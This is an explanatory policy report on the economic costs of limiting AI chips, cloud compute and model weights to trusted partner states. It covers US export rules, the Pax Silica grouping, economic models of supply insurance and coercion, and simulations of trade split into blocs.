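# The economic costs of restricting AI chips, cloud compute and models to trusted partner states

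## What is restricted, who counts as trusted, and what is being compared

Advanced artificial intelligence depends on specialised chips that train and run AI models, computing power rented from data centers, and the models themselves. Governments increasingly decide which countries may buy these, and sometimes which countries their own firms may buy them from. Many of the rules give buyers or suppliers from some countries better terms because of those countries' political or security ties. This report calls such countries *trusted partner states*. An *origin rule* is any restriction that admits or excludes products or firms by country, regardless of their individual properties.

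Supporters expect such rules to keep dangerous capabilities away from adversaries and make supply dependable. Critics expect higher prices, lost sales and slower innovation. Both could easily be right, in which case the argument is about how much a restriction costs, who pays, and how much it demonstrably improves safety.

### Four goods and how they travel

AI chips are physical goods, shipped to buyers usually inside servers and often through distributors. Only a few factories in the world can make the most advanced chips, so a buyer cannot copy one. Once a chip is delivered, the seller cannot easily take it back. It keeps working even if the manufacturer stops sending spare parts and software updates, and the buyer can resell it to someone who takes it across a border, which export officials call diversion.

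*Cloud compute* is computing power rented over a network. The customer can log in from anywhere, and the provider can end the arrangement the same day. For years US export law left this trade largely unrestricted because nothing crossed a border. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) cites earlier official advice that a firm providing computing capacity does not ship the user any commodity, software or technology. Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best chips could therefore apparently rent them in nearby countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips as demand in China fell. A US rule of November 2026 now requires licenses for much of this renting.

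*Model weights* are the learned numbers that make up an AI model, and anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model. Copying the file costs almost nothing, and no one can recall a copy. Some developers release *open-weight models*, whose weights anyone may download and run on their own machines. Once the weights are public, export controls can no longer keep them from other countries, though a government can still tell its own residents not to use them.

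Most people use the strongest models through *hosted access*, meaning a service run by the model's developer or a cloud firm. The provider keeps the weights and can switch the service off. Hosted access is therefore the easiest of these goods for a government to control and the riskiest for a customer to build on. Users of two Anthropic models ran into this risk in June 2026 after a directive from the US government.

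### Restricting the seller, restricting the buyer

A *seller-side restriction* is a producing state's limit on who abroad may receive its chips, compute or models. The longest-running case in AI is the American license requirement for advanced chips going to China and other countries under a US arms embargo, which the regulations list as Country Group D:5. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports official guidance of May 31, 2026, which confirmed that a requirement dating from November 2023 also covers subsidiaries of companies headquartered in those countries, wherever the subsidiary is located. For example, a Chinese company's German office needs a license for a chip that a German company may be free to buy.

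Under a *buyer-side restriction*, a state limits its own purchasers to suppliers from approved countries. There are few pure examples for AI chips, and the best real case is also partly an export control. On May 13, 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, warned industry about advanced Chinese chips, including certain Huawei Ascend models. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, BIS warned that using them risks violating US export controls, with penalties that include fines, loss of export privileges and imprisonment. This is legally an export control, but for a company choosing hardware it has the effect of a ban on one country's chips, although it does not prescribe whose chips to buy instead. Proposals to bar Chinese AI models from American use would be purely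 buyer-side restrictions.

The direction of a restriction determines who pays first. When a producing state blocks a sale, its own manufacturer loses the revenue, whereas when a state forbids a purchase, its own customers pay a *price premium*, the extra cost of a permitted product over the cheapest excluded one that does the same job. A government can do both at once, or it can avoid prohibitions and use subsidies, diplomacy and shared standards to encourage *friend-shoring*, a shift of trade toward politically aligned countries.

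### The AI Diffusion Framework

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Biden administration announced a week before it left office, was the most elaborate attempt to define trust in export law. As BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) sets out, the framework required a license to send advanced chips almost anywhere, with exceptions that in effect sorted countries into three tiers.

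The top tier consisted of eighteen allies that could receive chips without individual authorization. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists them as Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The bottom tier consisted of arms-embargoed countries, and applications to export chips there would face a presumption of denial. Most of the world was in between, under national caps. BIS would presume approval for exports to a country such as Brazil or India until that country had received its allocation, and would deny further applications after that.

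The caps limited total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations. Small orders under a low-volume exception did not count toward the caps. Each recipient outside the embargoed countries could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year this way, or about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips at roughly 15,800 TPP each.

BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that large data center operators could apply for a standing authorization, and that chips sent under it would not count against the host country's cap. "National" authorizations were open to companies from anywhere except the embargoed countries and Macau, and set a ceiling for each location. "Universal" authorizations were open to companies headquartered in the United States or an allied state, and limited how a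 company could divide its chips among countries. Under a universal authorization, an American company with 100,000 controlled chips would have had to keep at least 50,000 in the United States and at least 75,000 in the United States and allied countries combined. It could have put no more than 7,000 in any other single country, so it would have needed at least four hosts to place the remaining 25,000 outside the allied group. Applicants also had to meet security requirements on ownership, personnel and supply chains, as well as FedRAMP High, a federal security standard for cloud services. The national caps would presumably have been tightest for firms too big for the low-volume exception and unable to get an authorization.

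The framework also put model weights under export control for the first time. It covered closed weights, which the developer keeps private, from models trained with 10^26 or more computational operations. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) notes that license applications faced a presumption of denial outside the same list of allies. Companies headquartered in the United States or an allied country could still move their own weights abroad without a license, except to embargoed countries. An American developer could therefore run its model in a Brazilian data center, but a license to send the same weights to a Brazilian company would probably have been refused.

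Open-weight models were exempt, and so were closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if they were trained with more than 10^26 operations. The release of a more powerful open-weight model in any country, including China, would therefore have freed some American closed models from control.

Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply with the main provisions. On May 13, the Trump administration said it would not enforce them. BIS justified the decision in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) by saying that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status". The announcement did not quantify any of these effects.

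The framework legally remained in effect after that day, although it is often described as gone from then on. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that Commerce had only announced a planned rescission, had taken none of the steps needed to complete it, and was declining to enforce a rule that remained in effect. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) accordingly advised exporters to keep checking transactions against the rule, since the government has five years to bring a case. The November 2026 rule on remote access formally rescinded the framework. For the eighteen months before that, companies had some reason to pay lawyers over a regulation whose main duties had never been applied, a cost that estimates of trade barriers tend to miss.

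### Pax Silica

The second design starts from supply chains. Pax Silica is a US-led grouping that began with a summit in Washington on December 12, 2025. Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States signed a joint declaration there, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) records that the EU joined on June 25, 2026. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August. A separate, looser AI Opportunity Statement had 35.

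Pax Silica does not itself forbid anyone to buy from outsiders. In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, the signatories say they want to reduce "excessive dependencies", give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology, act together against dumping and overcapacity, and cooperate in enforcing their existing controls. It contains no quotas, tariffs or list of banned suppliers. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) called the change from the Diffusion Framework an about-face and observed in March that no licensing requirement was attached "yet".

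On November 15, 2026, ten participants signed the San Francisco Declaration: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. The State Department's text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), describes in general terms the "sensitive technologies" and "critical infrastructure" that the signatories mean to protect. The department also proposed five working groups, on subjects from supply chain cooperation to security. Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e "dichiarazione di San Francisco"* describes the declaration as a non-binding political understanding that allocates no money. The wider initiative has a proposed $250 million fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports finding no record of how much of it Congress had appropriated or the department had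 spent.

China still objects to Pax Silica. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson opposing closed and exclusive groupings, although the State Department had said the initiative was not meant to isolate any one country. Members also have disputes with Washington. The Netherlands joined in June while its trade minister was lobbying against a US bill that would restrict Dutch sales of chipmaking machines to China, according to IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026).

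Only four of the nine countries that signed with the United States in San Francisco (Australia, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom) were among the framework's eighteen. The other five, India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the Emirates, would have been under caps. Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made, was one of the eighteen but not one of Pax Silica's seven founders. The day after the San Francisco signing, BIS released its remote-access rule, and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists Singapore among five destinations for which certain advanced chips now need a license. A country can therefore be trusted as a supply-chain partner and suspected of leaking finished chips in the same week, so anyone estimating what a "trusted bloc" costs has to specify which list they mean.

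### The costs, and who pays them

The costs at issue are higher prices, lost sales, compliance work, slower innovation and disruption when supply stops. They fall on different people.

| Cost | Producer | Buyer in a partner state | Excluded buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher prices | May gain, if the rule shuts out cheaper rivals | Pays the price premium | Pays more for smuggled or second-best goods |
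| Lost sales | Loses revenue, unless other customers take the stock | Little direct effect | Goes without, or turns to another supplier |
| Compliance | Licenses, customer checks, legal advice | Security standards, reporting, audits | Cost of finding lawful workarounds |
| Slower innovation | Less revenue for research | Fewer suppliers competing for its business | Less compute for research, but more reason to develop its own |
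| Disruption | Customers doubt its reliability | Loses a service it has built on | Loses chips, parts or updates at short notice |

Some of these entries are transfers. If a partner's hospital pays an extra $100,000 for admitted chips and all of it becomes profit for an American manufacturer, the hospital is worse off but the two countries together are not. The hours both sides spend on license forms, however, are a net loss. Adding up the table without separating transfers from net losses would overstate the loss to the group and hide the loss to the partner, who may well be asked to pay for a policy designed elsewhere.

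Losses to excluded buyers are also hard to count. The government that wrote the rule wants a Chinese military laboratory to run short of chips, but the same rule may leave a university in a capped country short, which nobody intended. The costs to excluded buyers should therefore be reported separately, so that readers can decide which of them they consider undesirable.

### What assurance means

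On the other side of the ledger, "security" and "trust" cover at least three things.

*Safety of the system* concerns a model's behavior, including whether it follows its instructions, helps a stranger make a weapon, or fails badly in a hospital or power grid. *Security against theft or diversion* concerns who ends up with the chips or the weights. *Security of supply* concerns whether a buyer can count on getting the product next year.

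A model often does well on one of supply, security and safety but not on the others. An open-weight model on a company's own servers offers excellent security of supply, since no foreign government can switch it off, and its weights are already public, so there is nothing to steal. Its safety still has to be tested, because the developer's nationality does not determine it. A hosted model from an ally may be safer and better protected against theft, but access to it could end overnight. The Diffusion Framework was mostly about diversion and theft, while Pax Silica is mostly about supply. The Framework did cite chemical and biological weapons, but its remedy was to keep powerful models away from malicious people, which does not change how safe those models are when anyone else uses them.

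*Verifiable assurance* is a claim about a chip, data center or model that someone other than the supplier can test. The claim that a server is in Osaka can qualify if there is *location verification*, a technical check of where a chip is physically operating. Japan's reliability as an ally may be true and relevant, but it doesn't verify anything about the server. Existing rules already mix the two kinds of claim. In January 2026 BIS began to consider sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) summarizes the conditions, which include third-party testing in the United States, checks on customers and on remote access, and certification that American buyers have enough supply. The customer checks address diversion and the certification addresses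 domestic supply, but none of the listed conditions addresses how safely a model trained on those chips will behave.

Country of origin can still help predict risk, because an ally's courts, customs service and laws make it more likely that a shipment stays where it should. Checking origin is also cheaper than inspecting a data center. An origin rule should therefore be compared with two alternatives. Compared with open trade, its benefit is whatever risk it removes. Compared with a rule that admits any supplier or buyer who passes a test, its benefit is only the risk it removes that the test would miss, plus the money it saves on testing.

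## Economic theory: when a trusted group can save money and when it cannot

A buyer that can choose among ten suppliers gains nothing from being limited to four of them, as long as the suppliers' offers stay the same and the buyer bears all the consequences of its choice. If a supplier from a trusted partner state offers the best value, reliability included, the buyer can choose it without an origin rule. Such a rule therefore either changes nothing or pushes the buyer toward a supplier it likes less.

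Sometimes a purchase puts other people at risk, and sometimes a supplier could offer a lower price if enough customers committed at once. Both can lead to a *market failure*, in which choices that make sense for each person separately leave the group worse off than it could be. Anyone who argues that a trusted group saves money needs to identify a market failure that sorting suppliers by country can fix.

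### Harm that falls on other people

The trade economist Chad Bown (2020), in *Export Controls*, imagines equipment that is harmless at home but dangerous once exported. Neither the seller nor the foreign buyer bears the harm, so they trade too much. If a sale is worth $10 million to them and creates an expected $12 million of harm to everyone else, it will go ahead even though the harm exceeds its value. The best policy acts on the source of the harm, which here is the export itself. If the harm is large enough, that can mean a complete ban.

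An export control is justified only if there is a real threat and the control reduces it. Bown gives the example of a proposal to stop General Electric selling jet engines to China. Unless the British government agreed to stop Rolls-Royce too, China would still get its engines and only General Electric would lose sales. Producing countries therefore have a good reason to act as a group. Doing so doesn't make engines or chips cheaper, but it means the lost sales bring some security.

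A similar argument applies to buyers. A hospital that installs a cheap server with a hidden flaw may put its patients and every organization on its network at risk, and it has little reason to consider their losses. A ban on servers from certain countries helps only with the flaws that an affordable security test would miss.

### Insurance against a cutoff

Suppose a company spends $100 million a year on computing, and suppliers inside the trusted group charge 15% more, or an extra $15 million a year. In any year there is a 5% chance that a government cuts off an outside supplier and a 1% chance that one cuts off an inside supplier. Buying inside the group therefore lowers the annual risk of a cutoff by four percentage points. This saves money on average only if a cutoff would cost the company more than $375 million ($15 million divided by 4%), nearly four times its annual computing bill.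 A bank that would stand idle for weeks might lose that much, but a firm that could move its work to another provider in a few days probably wouldn't.

In general, the loss has to exceed the extra cost divided by the difference between the two risks. The answer is therefore very sensitive to how safe the group really is:

| Yearly chance of a cutoff inside the group | Loss above which the $15 million premium pays |
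|---|---|
| 1% | $375 million |
| 2% | $500 million |
| 3% | $750 million |
| 4% | $1.5 billion |
| 5% | Never |

Members of a trusted group can cut each other off. The June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models applied to every foreign person, including allies, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Even a friendly partner can restrict access if it decides that some danger matters more than its customers' convenience.

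The company could do better than buying everything inside the group by keeping the cheap outside supplier and paying a trusted one, say, $5 million a year to stand by. If the two cutoffs are independent, the chance of losing both suppliers in the same year is 5% of 1%, or 0.05%. The standby contract therefore cuts the risk of losing supply by 4.95 percentage points, at a third of the cost of buying everything inside the group. It is worth buying if a cutoff would cost the company more than about $101 million. Assuming independence is optimistic, since a war over Taiwan would disrupt nearly everybody's chip supply at once. Still, companies usually insure against a cutoff by adding a supplier, and an origin rule would force this one to drop its outside supplier.

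A company that would lose $400 million in a cutoff can choose to pay the premium voluntarily, so the case for a government rule depends on losses the company doesn't count. Suppose instead that a cutoff would cost the company $250 million and its customers another $200 million. Paying the $15 million premium would save the company only an expected $10 million, so it declines. Counting the customers, the expected saving is $18 million and the insurance is worth having. A subsidy of a little over $5 million would persuade the company to pay the premium, without banning anyone.

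Grossman, Helpman and Lhuillier (2023), in *Supply Chain Resilience*, worked out when firms under-insure in this way. In their model, each firm needs one critical input. It can buy the input at home, abroad where it is cheaper but riskier, or from both places if it pays the fixed cost of setting up a second supplier. Disruptions can hit one supplier or a whole country. A firm that stays open during a disruption benefits its customers by more than they pay. Because firms don't collect that extra benefit, they tend to insure too little. But a firm that stays open also takes sales from rivals that would have been open anyway. The profit from those sales is not a gain to society, and it encourages firms to insure too much.

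Which effect is larger depends on how customers respond to prices. If a 1% price rise always costs a firm the same percentage of its sales, the two effects cancel exactly. Firms still charge more than their costs, so people buy too little. If the government can't subsidize purchases directly, it should subsidize second suppliers, with no preference for domestic ones. If customers become more sensitive as prices rise, which Grossman and colleagues think is true of many consumer goods, firms can easily over-insure, and the right policy may be a tax on second suppliers.

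When foreign inputs cost about as much as domestic ones but foreign supply fails more often, the government in the model still tends to favor foreign supply. This is because firms have already avoided the riskier country, so when domestic supply fails, few firms are left running and prices jump. Showing that a country is a riskier place to buy from therefore doesn't show that firms buy too much there.

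That model treats disruptions as accidents, but a hostile government cuts off trade deliberately. Grossman and colleagues point to work by Jagdish Bhagwati and T. N. Srinivasan (1976) in which the chance of a trade interruption depends on how much a country trades. Each importer ignores its own small contribution to that chance, and a tariff makes the importer pay for it. This approach fits political cutoffs better and is probably the best theoretical support for steering buyers away from a particular country. But it supports a charge on risky purchases, and a ban only where the risk is severe.

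### Scale from a guaranteed market

Designing an AI chip is a large fixed cost, so the average cost per chip falls as sales grow. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026), by the research firm Rhodium Group, uses this to argue for a trusted coalition. China has a huge protected home market that no single Western country can match. Rhodium therefore wants the United States and its partners to pool their demand into what it calls "China scale without China", a market closed to Chinese suppliers but competitive inside. Companies with that many secure customers could invest more and lower their costs.

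The guarantee can save buyers money only if it brings suppliers sales they would not otherwise have had, at a volume where unit costs are still falling noticeably. There must also be enough competition among suppliers to make them pass the savings on.

AI chips and cloud compute do badly on the first of these, by Rhodium Group's own figures, because there isn't much Chinese business for a closed market to hand over. Rhodium rates both as already dominated by the "G7+", meaning the G7, the rest of the EU and six other countries. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC alone has more than eleven times as much capacity for chips below the 7-nanometer generation as Huawei and its manufacturing partner SMIC have at 7 nanometers. Chinese cloud companies have hardly any share of the AI market abroad.

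An example with invented costs shows why that matters. Suppose a chip costs $10 billion to design and $10,000 apiece to make. At six million chips, about what Nvidia shipped of its Blackwell generation in a year, the average cost is roughly $11,670. Selling another 600,000 lowers it to $11,520, a saving of 1.3%, which is far smaller than a 15% premium. A newcomer selling 100,000 chips has an average cost of $110,000, and doubling its sales would cut that to $60,000. A guaranteed market could therefore greatly reduce the newcomer's average cost, but shutting out Huawei doesn't win it many customers because its main competitor is Nvidia.

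The argument fits better further up the supply chain. China produces about 79% of the world's germanium, which is used in the fiber-optic cable that data centers need in large quantities, and the alternative producers are small. Promised purchases could get new capacity built, but the price would rise first. Rhodium Group wants tariffs high enough to change where companies produce, as well as price floors for new suppliers. A buyer who pays an extra $15 million a year for five years and then saves $5 million a year needs fifteen more years to break even, before interest. If the obstacle is that each buyer is waiting for the others to commit, they could jointly promise to buy a certain volume and let anyone bid to supply it.

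Whether a trusted group can save money is harder to judge for models. National Law Review reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that directs users' requests to different models. Shutting them out would presumably move a lot of business to developers in partner states, who could then spread their training costs over more users. But the leading Chinese open-weight models are free to download, so the trusted alternatives would have to become very cheap before buyers saved money.

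In *AI Exports and the Dream of a "Tech West"* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), Ryan Fedasiuk argues that America should export advanced compute, "just not to China". This is close to open trade with one exclusion. It sacrifices less scale than exporting only to a short list of allies would, and its supporters can justify it by the danger of particular exports without promising anyone lower prices.

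Export restrictions can also reduce scale. Bown describes a 2020 study, commissioned by the American semiconductor industry, which estimated that American suppliers would lose tens of billions of dollars in revenue a year if foreign companies replaced them to keep their own Chinese business. Since that revenue pays for research, the next generation of American products would be weaker and would lose still more customers. An industry group has obvious reasons to emphasize the worst case, but Rhodium's argument relies on the same mechanism working in the opposite direction.

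### Cheaper checking among members

Countries with common rules could accept each other's inspections. If a Japanese auditor has approved a data center, and Australia and Britain trust the audit, the operator pays for one inspection instead of three. This saving depends on the rules matching, members enforcing them, and each member accepting the others' results without repeating the work. It also has to exceed the premium buyers pay for trusted suppliers. On a $100 million order with a 15% premium, the group would have to save $15 million on checks to break even, and few buyers spend close to that much on vetting a supplier.

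Savings are more likely under seller-side restrictions. Bown observes that licensing works like a tax that raises no revenue, even when officials approve every application. Exempting reliable countries removes some of that burden, but this is a saving only compared with requiring licenses for every country, because open trade would require no license applications.

In practice, partner status has not replaced checks. When the United States agreed in May 2025 to sell large numbers of advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, the deals came with strict security and reporting requirements for selected users, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*. Diversion depends on who runs a data center and who rents it, and a partner government may not know who the tenants are. Fedasiuk, interviewed in Hindustan Times'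 *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, cites a White House statement that the Chinese developer Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on servers in Thailand.

### Fewer rivals, and money moving between allies

The analysis so far has assumed a fixed premium of 15%, but suppliers charge more when they have fewer competitors. Suppose a server costs an outside firm $100,000 to supply, one trusted firm $105,000 and a second trusted firm $130,000. In an open contest, the outside firm wins by bidding just under $105,000. If the outside firm is excluded, the first trusted firm can win by bidding just under $130,000. The buyer then pays about 24% more, although the trusted firm's costs are only 5% higher than the outside firm's.

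The whole $25,000 increase becomes profit for the trusted firm. If the buyer is Japanese and the firm American, that is a transfer from one ally to another. The danger is greatest where there are already few firms. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply practically all the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need. Higher premiums also undermine the insurance argument. At a premium of 25% and a 3% chance of a cutoff inside the group, a cutoff would have to cost the company in the earlier example at least $1.25 billion to justify paying for the trusted supplier.

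Export controls can shift income between allies too. Bown supposes that the United States, a large producer of chipmaking equipment, restricts exports when there is no real threat. More equipment stays at home, so American chipmakers pay less for it. The world price rises, so foreign chipmakers such as TSMC pay more. Equipment makers in Japan and South Korea gain from the higher price, but by less than foreign chipmakers lose. American equipment makers lose more than American chipmakers gain, so such a restriction doesn't generally enrich the country imposing it. A government might impose one anyway because it cares more about its chipmakers, or because their costs fall as they take production from foreign rivals.

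Allies can't easily distinguish this from a control that protects them. Evidence of a threat is often secret, and it may be impossible to foresee every use of a new technology. An ally that suspects a control does not protect it may impose its own restrictions, and if enough countries do so, they all end up poorer.

### Dependence, coercion and fragmentation

In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described what they called *weaponized interdependence*. Global networks for payments, data and goods tend to run through a few hubs. A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or shut others out, and can use the threat of exclusion to get its way. On this view, close trade ties do not necessarily make countries safe from each other, because the most efficient network may also give a single government the most power.

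In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) model how countries defend themselves against coercion. Their main example is a payment system, which becomes more useful as more people join. A single world system is therefore efficient, but it leaves every alternative small and unattractive. The country that controls it, the hegemon, can tell foreign firms to comply with its demands or lose access.

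The most a hegemon can demand from a firm is the difference between what the firm earns with access to the hegemon's system and what it earns without it. If the firm earns $100 million with access and $60 million without it, the hegemon can extract up to $40 million. The hegemon wants to widen this gap, either by improving its own system or by discouraging the alternatives. The firm's government wants to raise the $60 million, because that is all the firm is sure to keep.

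In the simplest version of the model, the hegemon takes the full $40 million. The foreign country is then no better off for using the shared system, and using it draws business away from the home alternative. So each government subsidizes its own system and blocks the foreign one. Each withdrawal makes the shared system less useful to the remaining countries, which encourages them to leave too. The system fragments completely, and every country, including the hegemon, does worse than it would without coercion or self-protection. Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that this outcome is extreme, and their more general model produces only a tendency toward fragmentation. Chips also have weaker network effects than payments, since a chip computes just as fast if nobody else owns one, although shared software gives users some reason to stay together.

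Countries can avoid much of this waste, because the hegemon's power falls quickly once there is any decent alternative. Clayton and colleagues stress that controlling 95% of an input gives a hegemon much more power than controlling 85%. A standard formula of the kind they use illustrates this. If a country loses suppliers that accounted for a share *s* of its spending on an input, the cost of that input is multiplied by (1 − *s*)^(−1/(ε − 1)), where ε measures how easily buyers can substitute one supplier for another. With ε at 5, losing 95% of supply raises the cost by 111%, while losing 85% raises it by 61%. The difference is much smaller between losing 50%, which raises the cost by 19%, and losing 40%, which raises it by 14%.

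A small second source for the most concentrated inputs may therefore add a lot of security, even if it doesn't come from a close ally. This is awkward for a trusted group centered on American chips, because excluding Chinese suppliers protects the other members from China but makes them more dependent on the United States. Rhodium Group notes that the United States has already made some trade deals conditional on alignment with its export controls, which in effect discourages partners from buying Huawei chips.

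Partners might respond by each building their own chips, clouds and models, as Europe did when it built its Galileo satellite navigation system alongside America's GPS. Rhodium warns that such national projects duplicate equipment and leave it underused. If ten countries each build a $5 billion alternative, they spend $50 billion, when two shared ones might meet the same need for $10 billion. A group can therefore save money by sharing backups instead of having each member protect itself separately, and it could still leave everyone free to buy from outsiders.

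The hegemon can also gain from restraint. In the model of Clayton and colleagues, if it can commit to taking only a small part of what its partners earn from access, they keep using its system, and both sides do better than under full fragmentation. Bown (2025), in *How export restrictions threaten economic security*, similarly concludes that allies in general will have to accept limits on their export restrictions toward each other if they want to improve their security together. The San Francisco Declaration gives its signatories no guarantee of such restraint, as the new license requirements for Singapore showed.

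## Simulations of trade divided into blocs

Economists estimate what a divided world economy would cost by simulating one. They take a record of who buys what from whom, make some of that trade more expensive, and calculate how much each country's output falls. The estimated losses range from almost nothing to 13% of a country's gross domestic product (GDP), largely because the simulated policies differ. These simulations cover all kinds of goods, so none of these estimates measures the cost of restricting AI chips.

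### From a trade barrier to a cost figure

The simulations start from an input-output table, which records how much each industry in each country buys from every other industry. *Economic Costs of Friend-Shoring* (Javorcik, Kitzmüller and colleagues, 2023) uses the 2018 table from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), grouped into 39 countries and regions and 16 industries. In one of its examples, the Turkish car industry needs steel and can get it from Turkey, Germany or China.

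The modelers then assume a barrier that makes goods traded between blocs more expensive. If the increase is 20%, Chinese steel that used to cost a Turkish carmaker $100 costs $120. The carmaker moves part of its order to Turkish or German steel, and how much it moves depends on the elasticity of substitution. With an elasticity of 5, a 1% rise in the price of Chinese steel relative to German steel cuts the ratio of Chinese to German steel purchases by about 5%.

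Javorcik and colleagues took their elasticities from earlier research. Between suppliers of the same kind of good, these range from 0.37 for transport equipment to 51 for refined fuels, which are much the same wherever they come from. Between different kinds of input, the elasticity is only 0.2, because a carmaker can't simply replace steel with plastic when steel becomes expensive.

More expensive steel makes Turkish cars more expensive, even for buyers in countries that import no Chinese steel. Extra orders for German steel also push up German wages. The model adjusts prices and wages until every good has a buyer and every worker has a job. The barrier's cost to each country is the difference between its real GDP with the barrier and without it. Javorcik and colleagues regard the results as medium-term because workers can change industries but countries can't start trading goods they didn't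 trade before.

The effect of a trade barrier on an input's average price depends on the elasticity, ξ. Suppose buyers spend 20% of their budget for one input in the other bloc, and other prices stay the same. A 20% barrier then multiplies the input's average price by [0.8 + 0.2 × 1.2^(1 − ξ)]^(1/(1 − ξ)). A complete ban removes the term containing 1.2, which leaves the earlier formula for a country that loses some of its suppliers.

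| Elasticity | Price rise from a 20% barrier | Price rise from a ban |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4% | 25% |
| 5 | 2.8% | 5.7% |
| 10.6 | 1.9% | 2.4% |

The 20% barrier cannot raise the average price by more than 4%, because buyers can keep their old suppliers and pay 20% extra on a fifth of their spending. A ban removes that option, and the price rise at the lowest elasticity in the table is then ten times as large as at the highest. When the elasticity is high, a lot of trade can disappear at little cost. At an elasticity of 10.6, a 20% barrier cuts the other bloc's share of spending from 20% to about 4%.

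Javorcik and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't represent a complete shutdown of trade in an industry. This matters for AI because many of the rules on advanced chips work more like bans than like 20% surcharges. They also use an elasticity of 10.6 for electrical and optical equipment, the category that includes AI chips, which implies that buyers can switch suppliers easily. That may be reasonable for washing machines, which are in the same category, but few data center operators could switch that easily from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. The model therefore probably understates the harm from losing a given amount of chip trade.

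### Excluding a country, a bloc or everyone

Javorcik and colleagues based their main division of countries on a United Nations vote in March 2022. Countries that condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine form one bloc, and those that voted against the resolution, abstained or were absent form the other. The trade barrier between the blocs is either a tariff, whose revenue the importing country keeps, or an "iceberg" cost, which works as if part of each shipment melted on the way. Export licensing is closer to an iceberg cost because it raises no revenue.

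When both blocs impose a 20% iceberg cost on all goods and services from the other, every economy loses between 0.6% and 4.6% of GDP, and world GDP falls by 1.3%. If they impose tariffs instead, the losses are between 0.1% and 2.3%. If only the bloc that condemned the invasion raises tariffs, most of its members gain at the other bloc's expense, but Javorcik and colleagues don't expect the other bloc to accept this for long.

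*Economic costs of friendshoring* (Javorcik, Kitzmüller and colleagues, 2024) estimates losses of "up to 4.7% of GDP in some economies". Early versions of the study put the losses at up to 4.6% of global GDP, which is more than three times the global figure. Both numbers are for Morocco, and the higher one comes from a scenario that exempts refined fuels. Morocco missed the vote used to define the blocs, so the model cuts it off from the bloc it trades with most. The countries that lose most trade heavily with both blocs. Southeast Asia loses 2.9% of GDP, and Kazakhstan, Cyprus and Russia each lose 2.8%.

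Javorcik and colleagues also simulated two versions with a third group that keeps trading freely with everyone. Israel then gains 0.4% to 0.8% of GDP, and a group made up of Japan, South Korea and Singapore gains 0.1% to 0.2%. Australia, New Zealand and Brunei also stay neutral and still lose, but less than they otherwise would. All these countries lose when they join the bloc that condemned the invasion. Israel, Japan, South Korea and Singapore have since become founding members of Pax Silica. Pax Silica doesn't forbid trade with outsiders, so they may keep some of the benefits of neutrality, but a binding origin rule would put those benefits at risk.

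The model's blocs are a poor match for those in AI policy. Every version places India outside the friendly bloc, although India signed the San Francisco Declaration. Taiwan isn't in any of the named groups, so it apparently falls under "Rest of the World", which three of the four versions place in the unfriendly bloc. If so, those three versions are of little use for studying a chip alliance, because they separate the United States from the island where most advanced chips are made.

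Restricting trade with a single country costs much less than dividing the world into two blocs. Javorcik and colleagues simulated a 20% iceberg cost only on trade between China and the countries that condemned the invasion of Ukraine. They used it to represent China's Covid lockdowns, but it is mathematically the same as a trade restriction on China. China loses 1.5% of GDP, the group of Japan, South Korea and Singapore loses 1%, and Poland loses 0.5%. Southeast Asia gains 0.2% because it can replace some Chinese exports. Fedasiuk's proposal to sell advanced compute everywhere except China is closer to this scenario than to a world of two blocs.

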